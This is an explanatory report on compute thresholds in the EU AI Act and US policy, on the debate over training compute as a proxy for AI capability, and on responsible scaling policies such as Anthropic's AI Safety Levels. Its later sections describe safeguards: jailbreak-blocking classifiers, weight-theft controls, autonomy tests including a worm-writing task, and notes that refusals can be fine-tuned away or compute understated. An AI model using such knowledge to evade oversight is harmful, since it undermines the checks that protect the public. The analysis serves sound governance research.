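Two days after the deal, Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), objected in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that the threshold was too high. He knew of only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above it. He wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24 by delegated act to include GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already showed systemic risks.

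Hacker's main argument was that it costs less for a developer to fix a flaw in its model once than for the businesses that build on the model to fix it a thousand times. He also cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit, which estimated that compliance would add only about 1 per cent to the development costs of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. His threshold would have covered 19 models at the end of 2023 instead of four, according to Kumar and Manning's figures.

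The cost argument is a good reason to impose duties on smaller models, but it doesn't show that they belong in a class defined by the most advanced capabilities. GPT-3.5 was already well behind GPT-4 when Hacker wrote. His argument fits better with the Act's other idea, that the harm a model could do is what matters.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the opposite concern in March 2024. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted the thresholds into money. He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip, then the newest, would run at 40 per cent of its peak speed and perform 8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour, and that renting it would cost $2 an hour:

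10^25 operations ÷ (2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour) ≈ 3.47 million chip-hours

3.47 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $6.9 million

Clark multiplied the cost estimate by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which gave $10.4 million for the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for the American threshold. The result depends on the chip and the numerical precision it uses. Clark's figures for the older A100 chip, with the same allowance for failures, imply about $18 million for the EU threshold.

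Clark reasoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and AI systems than it had expected when drafting the law. Clark's employer trains models of this kind and so had a stake in the rules, but readers can check his arithmetic for themselves.

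Hacker and Clark could both have been right, because Hacker was writing about which models are risky and Clark about how many a regulator can handle. A single threshold can miss some risky models and still cover more models than a small office can examine.

### Counting the models

Kumar and Manning's forecast, published in April 2025, is the most careful attempt to work out how many models the threshold would cover. They started from the total amount of computation available for AI and divided it up:

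1. They projected that this total would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip production and spending, and 6.3-fold from the historical record. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher, and acknowledged that the choice was subjective.
2. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other uses.
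3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, when about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.
4. They simulated the releases 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the share of computation that the largest model takes and the division among sizes.

The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

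| Training compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

More models pass the threshold each year than the year before. Kumar and Manning tested their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens the test. For 2024, the method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. This is a somewhat better test, although Kumar and Manning had entered the actual size of that year's largest model.

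Epoch AI had counted 30 models by mid-April 2025, six of them released in the preceding two months. If developers had kept up that pace of three a month, there would have been about 55 models at the end of 2025 and about 90 at the end of 2026. Both figures are within the forecast ranges.

Second-hand reports of Epoch AI's data for spring 2026 differ. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* gave a total of 12 in April, and its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30 a few weeks later. A running total of released models cannot fall from the 30 counted in 2025 to 12, so the first figure must be a mistake or come from a narrower definition. The second figure is consistent with the 2025 count but adds almost nothing to it. The trend is much better established than the exact number for 2026.

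These totals differ from the number of models the Commission has to supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that some developers never offer their models in the EU, that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose, and that models released before August 2025 may be exempt. But a company that modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own. Their source also includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low.

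Clark's prediction has held up well for AI systems. The number above the threshold grew from four to 24 in the year after the deal and reached 30 before the duties took effect in August 2025. The evidence is weaker for companies, because one developer can account for many models and no published estimate shows how many companies the negotiators had expected.

### Attempts to change the number

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated a group of outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. The work resulted in six studies (European Commission, 2025). One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), deals directly with Article 51. Erben and colleagues proposed that regulators and expert groups assess the threshold continuously, with regular review periods, and that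 providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, before it starts. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

Doubts about using compute as the measure were growing outside the Commission. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) reported that efficiency gains, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) and reinforcement learning were undermining compute thresholds. It discussed qualitative criteria as an alternative and described the Commission as under-resourced.

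Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has often warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Act already allowed rebuttal, so they presumably wanted something clearer or easier to use. The Commission planned to brief member states on its plans on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, where they are represented.

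No new threshold followed. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* summarised an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Procedural rules for enforcement were at the top of the list. The Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold. In June, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* described a new page of answers from the AI Office, which explained, among other things, how the existing threshold related to the classification of systemic risk. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

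Parliament and Council could have changed the number themselves that summer, when they amended the Act to simplify it and postpone its rules on high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes many articles, but it does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which include the threshold. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of this package because it could change the number without new legislation.

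So the Commission began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 with the 2023 figure. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account from December 2026, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Whether a model passed 10^25 FLOP can therefore affect what the AI Office asks its provider.

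As of early December 2026, the Commission had adopted no delegated act changing the threshold, and it does not appear to have designated any model below it. It was dealing with other matters, such as asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same issue summarises an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who noted that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute. Without that capacity, a provider just above any threshold could understate its compute with little risk of being caught.

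### Why the Commission has been slow

The Commission has not published its reasons for waiting, so any explanation has to be partly a guess.

Some of the delay probably comes from the drafting of Article 51, which contains no review date, formula or number of models that would trigger a change. Because the 10^25 threshold is part of the law, changing it requires a formal act that Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission can act quickly on numbers in guidelines, which only explain how it reads the law. Its guidelines of July 2025 introduced a separate figure of 10^23 FLOP to help decide which models count as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be.

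The Commission would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, which President Biden's order had left open too. Of the two technical changes Article 51 gives as examples, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware, which makes training cheaper, is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leaders. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have cut the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. France and Germany's stated concern was the burden on their companies, but Article 51 permits a change only to reflect the state of the art. If the Commission had raised the threshold soon after their lobbying, it would have needed a convincing technical case to show that it wasn't simply doing them a favour.

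A higher threshold would also create extra work for the Commission. Models between the old and new figures would leave the stricter class, and the Commission could bring back the risky ones only by designating them one at a time, with evidence about each. It had postponed work on the criteria for these designations. A presumption takes much less work for an office with few staff, because providers have to report their models themselves and argue for any exception. This may be the strongest practical reason to keep an outdated number, although the advantage shrinks as more models pass it and the same staff have to supervise them all. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

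Timing gave the Commission further reasons to wait. It could not fine anyone under these rules before August 2026, so an outdated threshold did limited harm until then. A change close to that date would have unsettled companies that had spent a year preparing on the basis of 10^25. In his April article, Bertuzzi described the problem as reconciling adaptability with legal predictability, and a regulator that takes predictability seriously can nearly always find a reason to postpone an update.

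Surprise is unlikely to explain the delay. Clark published his prediction in March 2024, months before the Act became law, and legislators had already written the duty to update into the text. They foresaw that the threshold would become outdated but relied on the Commission to decide when it had.

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that would not need such a decision, one that covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a workload that a regulator could plan for. It would suit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models with the most advanced ones. Its weakness is that a new model could be exempt even if it were as large and as capable of harm as one covered two years earlier, because the largest models had grown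 since then.

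## Does training compute still indicate what a model can do?

Both thresholds assume that models trained with more compute are usually more capable, including in dangerous ways. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend this assumption most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), written at GovAI. When the paper appeared, the US order was in force and EU negotiators had agreed on 10^25 FLOP, so officials had adopted the measure before anyone published a detailed argument for it.

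### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk in three steps. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and more people rely on them. Each step is only a correlation, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

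Supporters of compute thresholds value training compute mainly for practical reasons. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already noted that developers can work out the figure in advance and that only rich ones can reach a high threshold. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. With the same methods, less compute also produces a worse model, so a developer can't simply cut compute without losing capability.

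Other measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to use. Testers can measure a model's capabilities only after it has been trained, they can rarely prove that it lacks a capability, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. "Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, also requires a measure of performance, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

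Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to decide only which models get a closer look. A developer above the threshold notifies the regulator and tests the model, and the test results determine which safeguards it needs. If the model is harmless, the developer can drop its precautions. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then studies the ecological risk in detail. It is acceptable for such a filter to catch many harmless models, since missing a dangerous model is much worse than requiring a notification and some tests for a harmless one.

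Little of this was in print when the thresholds were chosen. Heim and Koessler described the literature as relatively scarce and cited four earlier works that recommended compute thresholds. Two of these, *Frontier AI Regulation* and a proposal that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, were from 2023. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a broad survey of how governments could use their influence over computing, came out two months after the EU deal. It cautioned that compute alone does not determine what AI can do.

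An appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* reviewed the scaling laws and reported that compute tracks the breadth and depth of models' capabilities. But it warned that loss is an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks, and that particular abilities can appear unexpectedly. The paper also listed as an open question whether highly capable models would continue to need large resources. It suggested that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to concentrate on how people use them. So by July 2023 there was a published case for treating compute as relevant, but not for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 as a threshold.

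### Hooker's critique and the reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so any fixed threshold will soon be set at the wrong level. She also pointed out that no policy had justified the threshold it chose.

Her most striking evidence is about small models. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute than it looks, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 180 billion if it is trained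 on about 22 times as many tokens, and developers do train small models on very large amounts of text. Many of the comparisons are also between an older large model and a newer small one, so they show that the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. Compute could still be a decent guide among models of the same year.

Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. To justify a threshold scientifically, regulators would need to know the scale at which a dangerous ability appears. Scaling laws predict loss, but many abilities improve erratically, although code generation improves fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude. Researchers also often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. Hooker also noted that a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. This matters less when the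 threshold is used as a filter, since later tests should tell the two models apart.

Hooker argued that fixed thresholds work well for quantities whose distribution hardly changes, such as babies' birth weights. For AI, she proposed a relative threshold that would select the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year on an index combining compute with other measures. The EU already defines the risk of poverty this way, as an income below 60 per cent of the median. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) made much the same case and added that thresholds might draw safety staff away from harms that models already cause. Cohere, Hooker's employer, develops language models, so it had an interest in how regulators classify them.

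Heim and Koessler answered Hooker in an August 2024 version of their paper. They granted that she had raised relevant challenges but wrote that her essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They recommended that regulators review a threshold at least every couple of months and combine it with other tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had taken a similar position in June, arguing that thresholds for compute, capabilities and risk each have their own function and can't replace one another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month of his veto, similarly called thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advised lawmakers to allow for changes to the metric as well as the number.

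Despite the tone of the debate, both sides want thresholds to move and both want additional measures. They disagree about whether the relationship between compute and capability is stable enough for periodic updates to work. Hooker's alternative would give up advance notice, because a developer cannot know before training whether its model will be in the top tenth for that year. But the defenders' reply depends on regulators making the updates, and neither the US government nor the European Commission ever changed its threshold.

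### How quickly a fixed capability becomes cheaper

Algorithmic progress means that better methods or data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. If the requirement starts at C and shrinks by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

compute needed = C ÷ r^t

Take a capability that required 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, roughly the size of that year's largest training run. It started at five times the EU threshold, so a new model with the same capability can fall below the threshold once r^t exceeds 5. The result depends heavily on r:

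| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until below 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 28 months | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 18 months | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 2 × 10^20 FLOP |

Researchers' estimates span this range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the compute requirement fell two- to sixfold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates, in which the requirement halves about every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk. The paper identifies models that reached each level of capability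 with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast this minimum fell.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho acknowledged that the evidence is weak. Companies often don't disclose training compute, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and few estimates properly include the later stages of training. One critic calculated that the growth rate in one of Ho's own papers might be up to nine times too high.

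At the highest rate, 60-fold a year, a developer in December 2026 could match the best models of 2023 with about a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP, judging by a comparison in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. That result is hard to believe, so a rate this high probably can't last long for any one level of capability. But the EU would have a problem even at twofold a year, because the compute needed for the capability in the example would have fallen below 10^25 FLOP in April 2026.

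Past rates of algorithmic progress may exaggerate how quickly the thresholds become outdated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help mainly at large scale. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between parameters and training data. According to Ho's article for Epoch AI, the paper's experiments found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

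Developers had made both changes before either government chose a threshold, so neither change can explain later reductions. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models extrapolate the trend by another factor of 100,000. Ho thinks that better training data accounts for much of the progress, which could continue without new network designs. He notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

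How much this weakens a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) described how better algorithms both let developers with smaller budgets reach a given capability and let every developer do more with the same budget. The biggest spender therefore usually reaches a new capability first and has moved further ahead by the time others reach it. A compute threshold can still alert a regulator when a dangerous ability first appears, even if it misses later models that reach the same ability with less compute. It works much less well if the law is meant to cover every model with that ability.

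Lowering the threshold would bring the copies back in, along with many small developers. Kumar and Manning forecast that even a fixed threshold will cover more models each year. Heim and Koessler thought that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because society may also learn to cope with a given capability. For example, if defenders use AI to repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, an older model that can hack is less of a threat. *The Closing Window* (2026), however, argues that a threshold must come down as dangerous models need less compute, and that regulation through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one.

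### Distillation

Distillation makes the same problem more abrupt, because a smaller "student" model picks up much of a "teacher" model's ability without repeating its training. In an early case that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the compute used to train the student therefore leaves out nearly all the computation that produced its abilities.

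DistilBERT was tiny by current standards and did narrow language tasks, so the same saving may not apply to a model that can plan a cyberattack. Distillation also requires a teacher model that already has the ability. If that teacher exceeded the threshold, the regulator had a chance to examine the ability there first. This offers some reassurance when one company trains both models, but less when the teacher belongs to somebody else or its developer was never subject to the rule.

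### Computation after pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning and similar steps usually use about 1 per cent as much and developers repeat them so often that measuring each one would be impractical. But they also reported that techniques applied after pre-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Hooker cited the same research and range to conclude that thresholds ignored a large source of risk. Heim and Koessler thought such techniques were unlikely to let a model skip several generations, and suggested that a regulator could set its threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin.

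In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems and receives a reward for correct answers, which teaches it to work through long chains of reasoning before it replies. It can then give better answers when it uses more inference compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. That was still within the range that both sides had cited.

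Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that the effect could become far larger. Earlier research suggested that ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, turned this into a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, that gives:

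10^24 × 10^(0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

A model trained with a tenth of the compute in the EU threshold could then perform like one trained with six times the American threshold. Even with the most pessimistic figure in the range, 0.5, it would perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

Ord acknowledged that many techniques stopped helping after a certain amount of inference, though OpenAI had shown that o3, a successor to o1, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference helps most with problems that take people a long time and whose answers are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming. It also adds to the cost of every use, whereas a pre-training run is paid for once. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year, so cost is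 a weak long-term safeguard.

Adding inference compute to the count would not be simple, because it depends on what each user does with the model, while training compute is a property of the model itself. Ord described the change as a move from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses of objects. He suggested keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Developers could still tell in advance whether the rule applied, though Ord conceded that it would be more complicated, with fewer clear lines. By 2026, most leading models were trained this way, so the lower threshold would in effect become the standard one for new models, a hundred times lower than before.

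Thresholds work better in Ord's other scenario, where companies use a lot of inference during training, for instance to produce better training data. That computation happens before release, so a regulator can count it. The EU's definition, which includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, suits this scenario better than Heim and Koessler's narrower count. Their view that the later stages were too small to matter now looks wrong.

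### The evidence from GPT-5

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published when GPT-4 was current, defended the thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025. Each earlier model in the series had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025), OpenAI instead trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company had concentrated on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still did better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions, so a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

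This is one pair of models, and the compute figures are outside estimates that cover only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted. Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary, predicting that OpenAI's next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, and in September 2026 it led the general capability index on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, but a high score doesn't show how much compute was used to train it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts compute growth for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, so Ord's suspicion that pre-training might have stopped growing at GPT-4's scale looks too strong.

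Ansari (2026) reviewed the debate in September in *Beyond Training* and found that none of the EU, US and British approaches addressed inference. He argues that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier because inference, tools and memory also matter, and a modest model can accomplish much more when software lets it act repeatedly and keep notes. He still regards the thresholds as a useful first screen that needs other rules alongside it. This is close to what Heim and Koessler had proposed, except that the filter is now weaker. Training compute still distinguishes the biggest projects from the great majority of models, but it is a poor way to compare two leading models, and a fixed amount of it corresponds to a different level of capability each year.

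### What the researchers had foreseen

| Problem | Where researchers raised it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Before both thresholds |
| Loss is a poor guide to particular abilities | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Before both thresholds |
| Capabilities spread to developers with less compute | *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, November 2023 | After the US order, before the EU deal |
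| Distillation and inference compute escape the count | Hooker, July 2024 | After both thresholds |

The most familiar objection, that a fixed number will become outdated, was already in the passage that offered 10^26 as an example, before critics raised it. That passage also included a proposal for a threshold that declines by formula, which neither government adopted.

Inference compute is a less clear-cut case. Ord cites research from 2021 and 2023 on the trade-off between training and inference, so specialists could have raised the problem before either threshold existed. *Frontier AI Regulation* cited early work on step-by-step reasoning and on models that use tools, but its discussion of compute thresholds did not mention how these techniques might affect training compute as a measure of capability. Hooker made the connection a year later, two months before o1 was released.

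Nobody in this debate seems to have predicted how quickly the link between training compute and capability would weaken. Heim and Koessler did warn that their measure would fail if pre-training became less important to a model's final capabilities, but they expected any such shift to be gradual. Hooker thought the largest systems would probably keep growing in the short term, even as small ones improved. About a year later, OpenAI released a flagship model that was better than its predecessor and had taken less compute to train.

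## Responsible scaling policies: from proposal to industry norm and law

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) bases safeguards on what a model can do in tests rather than on its training compute, and commits the company to pause if the safeguards aren't ready in time. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable through either more compute or better methods.

The design came largely from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals (now METR), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's policy based on it took effect in September 2023, a week before METR published its general description of the design, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

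### How the first policy worked

METR listed five components of a good RSP:

- limits: the signs of dangerous capability that would make further scaling unsafe;
- protections: the safeguards that the company needs in order to contain the risk;
- evaluation: the tests that give early warning of those capabilities;
- response: a pause if a model passes the limits before the protections are ready;
- accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its promises and doesn't quietly change them.

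Anthropic organised its version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used by American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for models that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but don't raise the risk much, because they are too unreliable or add too little to what a search engine provides. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to replicate itself and operate without human help. The policy defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

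Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It admitted that this meant "building the airplane while flying it". Unlike biosafety levels, which apply to pathogens that scientists can already study, the higher ASLs applied to systems that nobody had built.

Each level has two sets of safeguards. Containment measures mainly protect the model's weights from theft. The company must have them in place before it trains a model at that level, because a stolen model can do harm even if the company never released it. Deployment measures restrict what people, including the company's own staff, can do with the model.

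A model might pass a danger line partway through training, between two tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It wanted the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. In the worst case, a model just misses the warning line at one test and grows fourfold before the next:

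4 × 1/6 = 2/3 of the effective compute at which the danger begins

The company would then still be warned in time. But the calculation requires some idea of the point at which models become dangerous, which is why Anthropic later dropped the sixfold margin.

If a test gave a warning and the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company could replace it, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the containment measures for that level were working. If the model had already passed it, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In an extreme emergency, the policy allowed it to loosen these restrictions.

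### ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic proposed to decide whether a model needed ASL-3 safeguards against these weapons by asking how much it would add to what an attacker could learn from search engines and textbooks. The tests had to measure the model's underlying knowledge, including anything it normally refused to share, because anyone who stole the weights could probably remove the refusals through fine-tuning for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training.

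The 2023 policy did not include the test. Anthropic planned to develop one with biosecurity experts by describing plausible attacks, working out which capabilities would make them significantly easier, and looking for measurable warning signs of those capabilities. It acknowledged disagreement at every stage, including about which attacks were realistic.

The safeguards were more definite. Security had to be good enough that terrorists and criminal hackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. The model could be released only if world-class experts, after dozens of hours of trying on each subject, failed to get seriously useful help with a weapon. The company would use automated systems to monitor for misuse and would quickly fix newly discovered weaknesses. It could give vetted researchers access to risky biological knowledge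 they needed for legitimate work, such as cancer research.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not established that the model needed the higher standard and adopted it as a precaution. By then, the policy also required ASL-3 safeguards for any model the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

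The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably extract a long series of answers, because someone building a weapon needs help with the whole process. It made no special effort to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also set up more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve access to the model weights, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

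The policy had given Anthropic a reason to prepare these safeguards before it was sure it needed them. However, the company also judged whether they were good enough. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with sensitive parts removed, argues that they met the company's own standard. Because the safeguards were ready when Anthropic released the model, the episode does not show whether it would have accepted a long pause.

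### The evidence in 2023

Nobody had tried a policy of this kind on AI models before Anthropic adopted one. The case for it relied on reasoning, analogies with biosafety and risk management in other dangerous industries, and a few early tests. Anthropic had evaluated a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks, and ARC Evals had helped test whether the model could act autonomously. The model was clearly below ASL-3 in both evaluations.

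The autonomy test was the most specific part of the 2023 policy. It had five sample tasks, which Anthropic described as placeholders, and each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a simple computer worm that would spread to poorly protected machines on a small network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, with about $1,000 of computation for each attempt, and it reached the warning line by passing half of the tasks. Anthropic chose the one-in-ten standard because developers can probably improve a model that succeeds occasionally. However, a model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts on average has only about a 65 per cent chance of passing a task.

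METR itself warned that the science of such tests was very new and that reliable early warnings without constant false alarms were "not assured". The first evidence of how the policy worked in practice came in October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and one round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, but the first matters for the whole design because the policy relies on tests to warn of dangerous abilities, and a test that underestimates a model won't do so.

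METR expected companies to learn by following the policies, but did not claim that the policies had been shown to work. It hoped that governments could later draw on the companies' experience, and on the people who had gained it, when writing rules. This is a reasonable argument for a voluntary trial but a weaker basis for a law, unless the trial has produced results by the time legislators act.

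### The debate of October 2023

Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, AI safety researchers were arguing in public about whether RSPs were a step towards stopping dangerous development or a way for companies to avoid stopping. Several of the main defenders had helped create the policies or had ties to Anthropic.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wrote that a very good RSP could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in the risk from AI. When a commenter called the figure wild, he explained that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". His estimate therefore assumed more than voluntary policies like Anthropic's. He claimed less for those, saying that they created urgency about safeguards and made a pause more likely if the safeguards fell behind.

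Christiano thought that a lasting, global and enforced pause on the most advanced AI would reduce the risk further, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without clearer evidence of danger. He also had reservations about Anthropic's policy. Its tests were rough, nobody had worked out how outsiders could audit its security, and the company could change the policy with its board's approval, though he would have preferred independent oversight. He also questioned the name, since people could reasonably object that a private company creating a 1 per cent risk of extinction was not "responsible".

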